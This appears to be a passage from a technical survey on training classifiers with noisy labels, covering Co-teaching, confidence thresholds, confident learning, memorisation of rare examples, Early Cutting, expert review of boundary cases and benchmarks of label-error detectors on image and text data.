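On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, ships with the correct label outnumber ships labelled "frog" by more than thirteen to one. Because ships look alike, their gradients largely add up, and early in training the push towards "ship" is more than ten times as strong as the push towards "frog". The network therefore first learns to classify all of them as ships. To fit a ship labelled "frog", it has to learn details that distinguish that image from the other ships, which takes longer. Until then, the wrong label has a high loss. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao et al., 2018) builds a training method on this delay.

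### Small-loss selection and Co-teaching

Small-loss selection trains only on the examples with the lowest loss in each batch. In the version by Han and colleagues, the share kept at epoch T is

R(T) = 1 − ε × min(T/10, 1),

where ε is the noise rate. At a noise rate of 45%, the method keeps everything at the start, 77.5% of each batch after five epochs and 55% from epoch 10 onwards. It starts high because an untrained network's losses carry no information about the labels, and it falls before the network has had time to memorise the errors. The schedule requires a noise rate, which the experimenters knew. In practice it has to come from an estimate on validation data.

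A single network that picks its own training examples can reinforce its mistakes. If it gives a wrong label a low loss, it trains on that label, and the loss drops further. Co-teaching uses two networks with different random starting weights:

1. Both networks compute the loss on every example in the batch.
2. Each network picks the share R(T) with the lowest loss.
3. Each network updates its weights on the examples that the *other* one picked.

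The two networks make partly different mistakes, so a mislabeled example with a low loss under one may still have a high loss under the other. The table shows test accuracy on MNIST, averaged over the last ten epochs. The middle column shows MentorNet, which here uses small-loss selection with a single network. In pair noise, all mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label.

| Noise | Ordinary training | One network | Co-teaching |
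|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20% | 94.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Uniform, 50% | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Pair, 45% | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the selection. The second network helps mainly under pair noise, where 55% of the examples in a class have the correct label and 45% share one wrong label, so a network's early predictions are less reliable. At 20% uniform noise, two methods that model the noise instead of discarding examples reached 98.3% and 98.8% accuracy, both higher than Co-teaching.

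When small-loss selection keeps a share of examples equal to the share of correct labels, it discards one correct label for every wrong label it keeps. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, kept the 60% of CIFAR-10 with the lowest loss at 40% uniform noise, and 10.4% of the labels they kept were wrong. The filter therefore removed about 84% of the wrong labels and 10.4% of the correct ones.

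### A fixed confidence threshold

A fixed threshold drops every example whose confidence is below some cutoff c, however many that turns out to be. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, write this as a loss function:

loss = 0 if p ≤ c, and −ln p otherwise.

An example below the cutoff has a gradient of zero, so it has no effect on the weights. It can come back later if training on other examples raises its confidence above the cutoff. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy for the first epoch. Without this delay, the rule could discard almost every example, since an untrained network with 100 classes gives each label a confidence of around 0.01.

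The best cutoffs were low, rising from 0.04 at 10% noise to 0.10 at 40% noise on CIFAR-10 and ranging from 0.01 to 0.02 on CIFAR-100. At these values the rule ignores only labels to which the network gives about the probability of a random guess, or less. Pellegrino and colleagues tried many cutoffs on data where they knew which labels were wrong, and picked those whose trained networks best helped to detect the errors. They say that no single setting is best everywhere.

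### Confident learning

One cutoff for all classes works badly if the model is more confident about some classes than others. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) sets a threshold for each class and counts the examples that pass it to estimate how many labels are wrong.

1. Split the data into four parts. Train a model on three of them and compute its probabilities on the fourth, then repeat for each part. No probability comes from a model that trained on the example, so memorisation can't hide an error directly.
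2. For each class j, set the threshold t_j to the average confidence of the examples labelled j.
3. Count an example labelled i as truly belonging to class j if its probability for j is at least t_j. If several classes pass, use the most probable one. If none passes, leave the example out of the count.
4. Rescale the counts so that they add up to the actual number of examples with each label.

Suppose images labelled "cat" have an average confidence of 0.9 and images labelled "dog" have 0.7, and these averages serve as the thresholds. An image labelled "cat" with a probability of 0.75 for dog counts as a mislabelled dog, but an image labelled "dog" with a probability of 0.75 for cat does not count as a mislabelled cat, because the threshold for "cat" is higher to allow for the model giving that class high probabilities too readily. If 800 of 1,000 images labelled "cat" pass some threshold,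 760 as cats and 40 as dogs, rescaling the counts to all 1,000 images gives an estimate of 50 mislabelled images.

The simplest way to clean the data is to remove the examples that step 3 assigned to a different class, and Northcutt and colleagues use this by default. They also describe two pruning rules that use only the estimated numbers of errors:

- *Prune by class* removes the estimated number of errors from each class, starting with the lowest confidence.
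- *Prune by noise rate* works on each pair of classes. If an estimated 30 images labelled "cat" are dogs, it removes the 30 for which the probability of dog exceeds that of cat by the most.

Prune by class and prune by noise rate rank examples in the same order when there are two classes, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose two images are labelled "cat". The first has probabilities of 0.10 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.45 for fox, and the second has 0.15 for cat, 0.84 for dog and 0.01 for fox. Prune by class removes the first image before the second, because its cat probability is lower. Prune by noise rate removes the second before the first, because the gap between its dog and cat probabilities is larger (0.69 compared with 0.35). A cautious option removes only the examples that both rules select. After pruning, weighting each class makes up for the examples removed from it.

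Northcutt and colleagues prove that the default method finds every error exactly under certain conditions, including that the noise depends only on the true class. *Learning with Confident Examples* (2017), which describes an earlier two-class method, also assumes uniformly random mislabelling for its noise estimates. Northcutt and colleagues' theorem also assumes ideal predictions, which give every dog the same probabilities, so no dog is more ambiguous than another. A more general version allows errors in each prediction, but only if they are too small to move a probability across its threshold. The theorem therefore provides little guarantee for images like B and D.

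### The four examples under each filter

The confidences of A, B, C and D were 0.99, 0.55, 0.02 and 0.45. For confident learning, the table assumes a threshold of 0.8 for both classes.

| Filter | A (correct, far) | B (correct, near) | C (wrong, far) | D (wrong, near) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff 0.10 | kept | kept | dropped | kept |
| Cutoff 0.50 | kept | kept | dropped | dropped |
| Cutoff 0.60 | kept | dropped | dropped | dropped |
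| Small loss, three of four kept | kept | kept | dropped | kept |
| Confident learning, default rule | kept | kept | dropped | kept |

All the filters drop C. Confident learning keeps both B and D because neither class reaches 0.8 for them, so step 3 doesn't count them. Only the cutoff of 0.50 separates B from D, and only narrowly. A filter strict enough to remove errors near the boundary will usually also remove correct examples there.

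### Correct examples near the boundary

The clearest measurement of this loss comes from semi-supervised learning, where only a few images have labels. The model assigns labels, called pseudo-labels, to the rest, and methods such as FixMatch train only on the pseudo-labels that have a high enough probability. This rule filters by distance from the decision boundary, because each pseudo-label is the model's own top choice.

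In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 200 labelled images and stopped halfway through training. Using the network's features, they divided each image's distance from the centre of its true class by its distance from the nearest other class centre, for all 50,000 training images. An image with a ratio of 1 is about equally close to both centres. The median ratio was 0.425 for the images FixMatch accepted and 0.985 for those it rejected.

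So the rejected images were far from a random sample, and the typical one lay close to a class boundary. But a median near 1 also means that nearly half of them were closer to a wrong class than to their own, so the model would often have mislabeled those images. The filter therefore removed useful images along with unreliable labels.

Their remedy, called BRC, leaves the filter as it is and tries to recover some of what it rejects:

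1. A small extra network takes each rejected image's features and predicted probabilities, and outputs a corrected set of label probabilities and a usefulness score.
2. To train the extra network, BRC takes a trial step of the main classifier on the corrected labels and measures the loss on reliable data, meaning the labelled images and the high-confidence ones. The extra network learns to make corrections that lower this loss.
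3. The rejected images with the highest usefulness scores, about 30–40% in the best settings, go back into training with their corrected labels.

BRC lowered the error in all 30 combinations of five base methods and six settings, by 1.49 percentage points on average. The largest gain was 4.97 points, on CIFAR-100 with 100 labels. But many of the gains were smaller than the variation between the three runs. For example, with 200 labels, BRC lowered FixMatch's error from 31.55% to 30.64%, but the standard deviation for the original method was 3.86 points.

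In one control experiment, Jiang and colleagues lowered the threshold of FlexMatch, a relative of FixMatch, from 0.95 to 0.90. Accuracy on a fixed set of boundary images rose only from 33.3% to 34.2%, compared with 46.1% for BRC, and overall accuracy fell slightly. In another, they returned the images BRC had chosen to training with their original pseudo-labels. The error was higher than with the base method alone for all three base methods they tried. With RegMixMatch, for example, it was 44.5% without correction, compared with 39.6% for the base method and 38.0% for full BRC. Boundary images seem to be worth keeping only if their labels improve, and a filter that can only keep or drop images can't improve their labels.

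### Rare examples

A model can also give a correct label a low probability because no other training example resembles it. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) explains why dropping such examples can reduce accuracy. He treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different bird species in different settings. Most images belong to a few common subpopulations, and the rest belong to a long tail of rare ones. A large dataset will then contain many subpopulations with a single example each.

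The rest of the data is little help in predicting the label of such an example, so the model has to memorise it. With n training examples, a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of the population is likely to turn up again in the test data, and memorising its one training example can improve accuracy on all its members. If the subpopulation is far rarer than that, memorising gains almost nothing. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the best strategy is to memorise all such examples.

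Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. Each of these that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to the expected test error, where n is the number of training examples. With ten balanced classes, a model that fits none of them would still guess a tenth of them correctly, so its error would be about 7 percentage points above the optimum of roughly 15%.

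The argument needs several conditions:

- Subpopulations with frequencies around 1/n must make up a substantial share of the data.
- The model must be unable to work out the label from other examples.
- What the model learns from one example must carry over to others in the same subpopulation.
- The label in the dataset must be more likely to be correct than any other label. Feldman multiplies the cost of not fitting by the size of this advantage.

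Label noise weakens the argument through the last condition. At 40% uniform noise with ten classes, a label has a 60% chance of being correct, and each alternative has about 4.4%. The correct label's advantage is 0.56, so the added error per example falls from 0.47/n to about 0.26/n. Under 45% pair noise the advantage is only 0.10, and the added error is about 0.05/n. Feldman's argument also doesn't justify keeping C. When a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the model can infer the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

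Feldman calls a label memorised if models trained with the example usually predict it and models trained without it usually don't. Confident learning takes its probabilities from models trained without the example, so a memorised label will tend to get a low confidence, whether it is a rare correct label or an error. The default rule offers some protection because it keeps an example if the model spreads its probability over many classes. Prune by class offers less because it uses only the probability of the assigned label.

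Self-influence has the same weakness, since it is high for both mislabelled and useful rare examples. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, the two differ in their influence on other data, as a useful rare example strongly affects the prediction on at least one test example.

How much this matters on ordinary datasets is uncertain. Feldman cites networks trained with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can depend on any one example. They reached 98% on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without privacy. This fits the theory, but private training also adds noise to the learning process, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to memorisation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, considers it unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical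 datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of what it has memorised, which would make them more valuable than in Feldman's account.

### Wrong labels that the model learns early

Filters can also keep wrong labels, and the ones they keep may be the most harmful. Yuan and colleagues use the term *mislabelled easy examples* for images whose wrong labels the network predicts early in training, when most filters trust its predictions. Two such images are a photograph of an airplane above the sea labelled "ship" and an image with a mostly orange background labelled "orange".

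To compare the harm from mislabelled images learned at different times, Yuan and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, meaning noise whose rate depends on the image. They recorded when the network learned each label, defined as the first time it predicted that label in two consecutive epochs. They then sorted the 20,000 mislabelled images by this time, split them into five groups of 4,000, and trained a new network on each group combined with the 30,000 correctly labelled images. All five training sets had a noise rate of about 12%, but the earliest-learned group lowered test accuracy the most.

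Influence functions also suggested that mislabelled images learned earlier do more harm. The average harmful influence on clean validation images was 4.96 for the 4,000 mislabelled images learned first and 3.01 for the 4,000 learned last.

The network's features provide a possible reason. In a run with 20% instance-dependent noise, 53.8% of the mislabelled easy examples were closer to the centre of their labelled class than to the centre of their true class, compared with 5.4% of the other mislabelled images. A ship labelled "frog" at random shares little with frogs, so the network can memorise it as an exception without changing how it recognises frogs. But an airplane above the sea labelled "ship" does share something with ships, so learning its label strengthens a rule linking sea to ships, which the network will then apply to other airplanes.

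The remedy, called Early Cutting, checks early-learned examples against the same network at a later stage, when it has learned more about each class:

1. Select the examples whose labels the network learned earliest.
2. Continue training until the network begins to overfit, and score the earliest two-thirds of the selected examples with that later network.
3. Remove an example if it meets three conditions: its loss is in the top 10%, the network's confidence in its own prediction is in the top 20%, and the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels is in the bottom 20%.
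4. Repeat the process on the remaining data, then train a new network from scratch on the final selection.

High loss and high confidence together mean that the later network firmly predicts a class other than the label. The slope condition is meant to keep images that are hard but correctly labeled, whose loss tends to change more when the pixels change slightly. The filter still removes a few correctly labeled images, but early-learned images are plentiful and often redundant, so removing them does little harm.

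The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a single selection that kept 60% of the data, at a nominal noise rate of 40%. The first two columns give test accuracy, with the share of wrong labels among the kept examples in brackets. The baseline selects examples by how early the network learns them.

| Noise | Early-learned examples | With Early Cutting | Extra examples removed | Share of these mislabelled |
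|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 89.39% (4.57%) | 89.66% (4.94%) | 98 | 56% |
| Pair | 84.71% (10.19%) | 85.88% (9.52%) | 161 | 46% |
| Instance-dependent | 83.12% (12.52%) | 84.31% (12.06%) | 300 | 91% |

Under instance-dependent noise, removing 300 images raised accuracy by 1.2 points but hardly changed the noise rate, as one would expect if a few wrong labels cause much of the harm. Under uniform noise, accuracy rose by only 0.27 points, about as much as it usually varies between runs.

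The full method, with repeated selection, reached 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, compared with 82.8% for ordinary training and 81.9% for Co-teaching. On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, it reached 66.5%, compared with 58.6% for the best competing method. Yuan and colleagues warn that with severe noise or classes of very unequal size, their conditions may fail to separate mislabelled easy examples from correctly labelled hard examples in rare classes, and so remove data those classes need.

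### Filtering when errors cluster near the boundary

The early-learned selection in the table kept 4.6% wrong labels under uniform noise and 12.5% under instance-dependent noise. Uniform errors contradict the labels of similar images, but when errors depend on the image, similar images tend to have the same wrong label, and the network learns it as if it were correct.

A formula from Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, makes this precise for two classes. Let η(x) again be the true probability of class 1. Let ρ₊(x) be the chance that an example of class 1 gets the wrong label, and ρ₋(x) the same for class 0. The probability of seeing label 1 is then

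(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) × η + ρ₋.

A model trained on the noisy labels learns this probability, not η. If the two error rates are equal, the probability still crosses one half where η does, as Menon and colleagues proved. If they differ, the learned boundary moves. Suppose that near the boundary ρ₊ is 0.4 and ρ₋ is 0.1. The model's boundary then lies where η is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the model predicts class 0 for every input between the two boundaries.

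For inputs where η is 0.7, the model's confidence is 0.45 for label 1 and 0.55 for label 0, so a cutoff of 0.5 drops the examples labelled 1 and keeps those labelled 0. About 7% of the dropped examples are mislabelled, compared with about 51% of the kept ones, so the filter makes the data worse in this region.

Cross-validation doesn't prevent this, because the model for each part of the data trains on the other parts, which contain the same kind of errors. Co-teaching has a similar limitation. Its two networks start from different weights, which helps with mistakes they don't share, but here both learn from the same shifted labels. The problem is worst in the wedge between the labeller's boundary and the true one, where a network that has learned the labeller's boundary predicts every wrong label.

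### Sending boundary cases for review

If filters fail on ambiguous examples, one option is to get better labels for them. *Training with Low-Label-Quality Data* distinguishes wrong labels far from the boundary from wrong labels on examples that are hard to label. The method prunes the first kind, along with high-confidence examples that would add little to training. It keeps the examples near the boundary and sends them to several reviewers. Applied to the four examples, it would drop C and probably A, and have people check B and D. Combining pruning with extra review improved on the original pruning algorithm on public datasets and on internal data from Meta.

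Zhu and colleagues use a small, expert-checked dataset to correct the model's threshold. The checked examples have both a noisy and a verified label, so they can be used to estimate ρ₊ and ρ₋.

1. Estimate the probability of label 1 from the large noisy dataset.
2. Move the threshold from 0.5 to 0.5 − (ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2. In the example above, it moves to 0.35.
3. Relabel every example whose estimated probability is further from the new threshold than some safety margin. In the example, inputs with a probability of 0.45 would get label 1 if the margin were below 0.10.
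4. Treat the examples inside the margin as boundary cases, and either ask experts to label them or give them random labels that change every epoch.

The random labels follow the estimated true probability. An input with an estimated η of 0.7 gets label 1 in about 70% of epochs, so the model doesn't learn a single, possibly wrong, label as certain. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with expert labels, the error has an upper bound that shrinks at the same rate as the bound for a fully clean dataset of the same size. Using random labels instead adds a term to the bound, and this term can be large if the checked dataset is small. Zhu and colleagues also show that the share of examples that need review tends to zero as both datasets grow.

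These results require ρ₊ + ρ₋ to be below 1 everywhere. The wedge breaks this condition because every label there is wrong. The number of checked examples is also a constraint, because if the error rates depend on the image, the method has to learn two functions of the input from the small dataset instead of two numbers.

Review can also take a lot of work. In the Gaussian model with 14.4% wrong labels, the tenth of the data nearest the true boundary contains only about 31% of the errors, and even a perfect reviewer would have to check the nearest half to catch about 93%. Real reviewers also make mistakes on ambiguous images. For example, the three-person majority vote on CIFAR-10N only halved the error rate.

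## Which scores find wrong labels best?

A filter can only remove the wrong labels that its score ranks near the top. Test accuracy after retraining is a poor measure of that ranking, because it also depends on how useful the discarded correct examples were and on how much the remaining errors harm the new network. Several studies therefore test only how well scores detect wrong labels. They rank all the examples in a dataset with known errors and count how many of the wrong labels appear near the top.

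### Measures of detection

A detector flags the examples whose scores pass a cutoff. Its *precision* is the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled, and its *recall* is the share of mislabelled examples that it flags. Flagging more examples raises recall and usually lowers precision, so papers often report *average precision*, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the noise rate.

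The AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong label above a random correct one, so it does not depend on how rare errors are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a detector ranks 500 correct labels first, then all the wrong ones, then the rest. Each wrong label outranks 9,400 of the 9,900 correct ones, so the AUROC is about 0.95. But a person who checks the first 500 examples finds no errors.

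Pickler and colleagues instead fix the number of flagged examples at the number of wrong labels in the dataset. They report the share of wrong labels that each detector misses (the false negative rate, or *miss rate*). Each detector therefore flags one correct label for every wrong label it misses, so its precision and recall both equal 100% minus the miss rate. For example, if 20% of 50,000 images have wrong labels, a detector with a 10% miss rate flags 10,000 images, of which 9,000 are mislabelled. If experts then relabel all the flagged images correctly, the noise rate drops from 20% to 2%.

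If a detector flags as many examples as there are wrong labels, random flagging misses 80% of the errors at 20% noise and 91% at 9% noise, so miss rates from datasets with different noise rates are not directly comparable. Choosing how many examples to flag this way also requires the noise rate, which the experimenters knew but a practitioner would have to estimate.

### Three choices in building a detector

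Pickler and colleagues describe a detector by three choices:

1. *Where the predictions come from.* In-sample predictions come from a network that trained on the example. Out-of-sample predictions come from cross-validation, which scores each example with a network that never saw it.
2. *How to measure disagreement with the label.* The options are the cross-entropy loss, the signed margin, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a bounded relative of the loss), and a plain check of whether the network predicts the label.
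3. *How to combine epochs.* One can use the last epoch alone, average the scores over all epochs, average the probabilities first and compute one score from them, average the network's weights, or record how early the network learns the label. A more elaborate method, CTRL, clusters examples by their loss over stretches of training and counts how often each one lands in a high-loss cluster.

Small-loss selection uses the in-sample loss at the latest epoch, and AUM averages the in-sample signed margin over epochs. Pickler and colleagues laid the methods out this way and found 13 combinations that they had not seen in earlier work. They tested eight of them.

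One of the eight is the signed margin of the averaged probabilities. It averages the softmax probabilities over all epochs, then subtracts the log of the highest average for any other class from the log of the assigned label's average. A single epoch affects this score less than it affects AUM. Suppose a two-class network gives a wrong label a confidence of 0.1 in each of three epochs, then memorises it and gives it 0.9999 in the fourth. The margins are −2.20 in the first three epochs and +9.21 in the fourth, so the AUM is +0.65 and the label looks correct. The average confidence is 0.325, which gives a margin of −0.73, so the label still looks suspicious.

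All these scores use only the outputs of networks, so the benchmark includes no influence estimates.

### Results on images and tabular data

The benchmark has 17 settings. Six add uniform or pair noise to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and four use real labeling errors: two versions of CIFAR-10N, the part of Clothing-1M that has checked labels, and Food-101N, a set of food photographs. The other seven are tabular datasets with 20% uniform noise. Where the noise was artificial, Pickler and colleagues first tuned the networks on clean data, then adjusted the settings with noisy training and validation labels. For Clothing-1M and Food-101N, they tuned with noisy labels only, as a practitioner without clean labels would have to.

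The table gives miss rates in percent for nine of the ten image settings. Confident learning appears in its prune-by-class version with cross-validation.

| Dataset and noise rate | Loss, last epoch | Average confidence | AUM | Margin of averaged probabilities | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform 20% | 9.0 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform 50% | 8.5 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
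| CIFAR-10, pair 20% | 13.3 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 20% | 12.6 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-100, pair 20% | 49.3 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 17.7 | 63.1 |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote, 9% | 33.9 | 25.2 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, "worst", 40% | 15.8 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 16.5 |
| Clothing-1M, 38% | 32.3 | 31.6 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 38.4 |
| Food-101N, 19% | 43.8 | 33.1 | 37.7 | 35.1 | 44.7 |

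The margin of averaged probabilities had the lowest miss rate on three of the four sets of real errors and came within two points of the best on the fourth. In all six settings with artificial noise, it was within one point of the best. Pickler and colleagues recommend it as the default when nothing is known about the noise, but note that no score is best in every setting.

Their further claim that it is near-optimal in all 17 settings seems too strong for the tabular data. On a dataset of fetal heart recordings it missed 30.6% of the errors, while a version of CTRL missed 20.9%. On a dataset of human activities it missed 8.3%, compared with 3.9% for CTRL. But on the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N, CTRL's loss-based version missed 44.5%, even though the experimenters had given it the true noise rate.

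The gap between last-epoch loss and the best score depends on the noise. Under uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the loss missed only two or three percentage points more of the wrong labels than the best score did. On the "worst" labels and the clothing data, it was three to four points behind. Under pair noise on CIFAR-100, it missed nearly half of the wrong labels, while the margin of averaged probabilities missed 18%.

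The three-class examples E and F from earlier suggest why. The loss ranks E as more suspicious, but E's remaining probability was spread over two classes, as it might be for a hard image with a correct label. The margin ranks F as more suspicious, and nearly all of F's remaining probability was on one other class, as expected for an image mislabelled under pair noise, since the network has seen many such images under both labels. Pickler and colleagues think real errors resemble pair noise in this respect, because people confuse an image with a few related classes. The margin's advantage on CIFAR-10N and Clothing-1M fits that view.

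Averaging over epochs helped almost as much as the choice of measure. On the majority-vote labels, replacing the last-epoch loss with average confidence cut the miss rate from 33.9% to 25.2%. The result was similar across models on Guo's test images, where the average confidence of 66 classifiers found wrong labels about as well as requiring all 66 to fail.

Cross-validation, which confident learning uses to prevent memorisation from affecting its probabilities, mostly made it harder to find wrong labels. AUM had a lower miss rate in-sample than out-of-sample in all ten image settings. Under pair noise on CIFAR-10, for example, the rates were 8.3% and 18.7%. Pickler and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Each network in cross-validation trains on less data, and networks from different folds may differ in their general level of confidence, which distorts the merged ranking. On three tabular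 datasets where the networks had memorised many errors, cross-validation did improve scores from a single epoch, but averaging in-sample scores over epochs helped more.

This test might make confident learning look worse than it is, because the method's own rules determine how many examples it flags, and a fixed budget forces arbitrary choices among ties. Pickler and colleagues therefore also compared it with the margin of averaged probabilities using the number of examples flagged by the default rule as the budget for both. On Food-101N, confident learning missed 68.1% of the errors and the margin missed 40.5%. On the "worst" labels the figures were 31.4% and 24.9%, and on Clothing-1M they were nearly equal, at 52.1% and 50.1%.

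Tuning the range of epochs to average over helped the margin score little. Choosing the range with a tenth of the training labels checked by hand lowered its miss rate on the majority-vote labels only from 23.3% to 22.3%. Some weaker methods gained more. Under pair noise on CIFAR-10, checking 1% of the labels was enough to cut the miss rate of the loss averaged over epochs from 15.9% to 7.8%.

No score can help much when wrong labels outnumber correct ones. In one of the 14 clothing classes, 1,185 of 1,334 labels were wrong, and most detectors did no better than random guessing. On the four sets of real labels, even the best score missed between an eighth and a third of the errors, a good deal more than under uniform noise.

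### Text and pretrained models

The benchmark contains no text, for which practitioners normally start from a pretrained language model. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) tried a simple detector. They fine-tuned such a model on the training split, computed its loss on every example in a held-out split, and had people check the examples, starting with the highest loss. An ensemble version averaged the probabilities of the three best models from a hyperparameter search.

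The ensemble beat confident learning at finding wrong labels on two sets of reviews, from IMDB and Amazon, and on four smaller problems that had better labels to check against. Measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is close to average precision, the ensemble scored 0.60 on IMDB against 0.24 for confident learning, and 0.40 against 0.31 on Amazon. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, it scored 0.61 against 0.17 when 5% of the labels were replaced by ones that dissenting annotators had chosen.

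Chong and colleagues counted real errors in the review datasets by giving every flagged review to five paid workers. If at least three agreed with the original label, the flag counted as a false alarm. Otherwise the label counted as an error, whether a majority chose the same other label or no label got a majority.

| Test set | Detector | Reviews flagged | Majority for another label | No majority | Confirmed errors |
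|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Confident learning | 1,310 | 183 | 358 | 41% |
| IMDB | Pretrained ensemble | 1,310 | 328 | 581 | 69% |
| Amazon | Confident learning | 1,000 | 357 | 148 | 51% |
| Amazon | Pretrained ensemble | 1,000 | 517 | 143 | 66% |

On the Amazon reviews, a filter that dropped everything confident learning flagged would lose almost one correct label for each wrong one. The measured precision also depends on who checks the flags. In an earlier check of the same flags, the developers of confident learning confirmed 55% on IMDB and 73% on Amazon. Chong and colleagues found that the workers in that earlier check spent about five seconds on each review and hardly agreed with one another. Chong and colleagues added a qualification test and hidden control questions, which raised agreement with experts from 52% to 72%. Even so, many of the confirmed errors on IMDB are reviews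 on which the workers couldn't agree, and calling those labels wrong overstates the case.

The comparison between loss and confident learning also reflects a difference in models, because the confident learning results came from networks without pretraining. When Chong and colleagues applied confident learning to their own ensemble, it flagged 316 IMDB reviews, of which 276 were errors. The 316 reviews with the highest loss also contained 276 errors. On Amazon, confident learning found 260 errors among the 381 reviews it flagged, while the 381 with the highest loss contained 291. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the better model, and confident learning adds little once the model is good. Across 13 pretrained models, detection improved with a model's score on GLUE, a general test of language understanding (r² = 0.79).

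Real errors were harder to find than artificial ones here too. Wrong labels had distinctly high losses when the noise was uniform or class-dependent, but when they came from dissenting annotators, their losses overlapped with those of correct labels. In one set of tweets for part-of-speech tagging, the crowd workers' majority labels disagreed with the experts' labels about 20% of the time. The ensemble scored only 0.48 on that set, compared with 0.41 for confident learning. The ensemble had been trained on the same crowd's labels, and Chong and colleagues observe that fine-tuned models quickly learn systematic errors of this kind.

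Detection quality also varied from run to run, even when only the random seed changed. It varied about three times as much as the model's accuracy on its own task.

*Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* reports a much less encouraging result on SNLI with uniform noise, where removing the hardest examples helped although they were hardly more likely to be mislabelled. The score that worked best for pruning also failed to pick out wrong labels. It measures how much the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input varies during training, and removing the examples with the lowest values beat random pruning at every noise rate when the cuts were large. At 30% noise, though, the removed examples overlapped with the mislabelled ones no more than a random sample did (a similarity index of 0.11 in both cases), so the gains came from keeping more useful examples,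 not from removing more of the errors. Another score, which compares the model's probability for the label with and without the input, should be negative for a suspicious label, but only 6% as many examples had negative values as were mislabelled.

Either of two differences could help explain why loss did so well on SNLI in one study and similar scores did so badly in the other. Chong and colleagues used a stronger model and scored held-out data, while the other study used a small BERT model with 29 million parameters and scored the examples it had trained on. A weak model often disagrees with correct labels, and a model that has memorised its training data rarely disagrees with wrong ones. None of these experiments varied model strength and the use of held-out data separately.

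### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.7 are correct. Classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be underconfident about rare classes, so a detector that relies on confidence flags examples from these classes as mislabeled just because they are rare.

Calibration can fix this because it changes how examples with different labels compare. Suppose that when a two-class network gives the rare class a probability of 0.30, that class is correct 60% of the time, and when it gives 0.60, that class is correct 85% of the time. The detector flags an example with the rare label and a confidence of 0.30 before one with the common label and a confidence of 0.40 (so 0.60 for the rare class). Calibration changes these confidences to 0.60 and 0.15, so the detector flags the common one first.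 The order among examples with the same label doesn't change, apart from ties. Confident learning sets a separate threshold for each class for a similar purpose.

Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, tested the idea on 19 tabular and text datasets whose label errors came from keyword rules such as "a review containing *pleasant* is positive". They fitted the correction on a held-out set with clean labels and applied it to the networks behind four detectors (AUM, small loss, average held-out confidence, and agreement among held-out models). They then filtered the data and trained a linear classifier on the remaining examples. Calibration significantly lowered the final test loss for all four detectors. As the filter got stricter, it removed examples from rare classes faster than the rest without calibration, but at the same rate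 with it.

These results measure the whole process, not just the ranking of wrong labels, so part of the benefit may come from keeping rare examples rather than finding more errors. They also depend on clean calibration data. Chibane and colleagues write that calibration seems to help whatever the noise in the calibration set, but when that set contained the same kind of errors as the training data, the results scattered evenly on both sides of the uncalibrated baseline, which looks like no benefit on average. The clean set can be small, since improvements began with a few dozen examples and levelled off in the hundreds.

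### Influence estimates as detectors

Loss and margin measure how poorly the model fits an example. An influence estimate can in principle measure whether an example is harmful, meaning that removing it from training would lower the loss on other data. This should be better evidence of a wrong label, since the model fits a hard but correctly labeled example poorly even though the example isn't harmful.

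In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) used influence scores to find wrong labels in MNIST. They kept only the digits 4 and 9, changed a fifth of the 9s to 4s, and trained a small convolutional network. They then estimated each training image's average influence on the misclassified test images, using only the diagonal of the Hessian. At a suitable cutoff, the method flagged just under 90% of the changed labels (the paper's conclusion says over 90%) and 0.40% of the correct ones. With about 1,190 changed labels among 11,800 images, its precision was roughly 96%.

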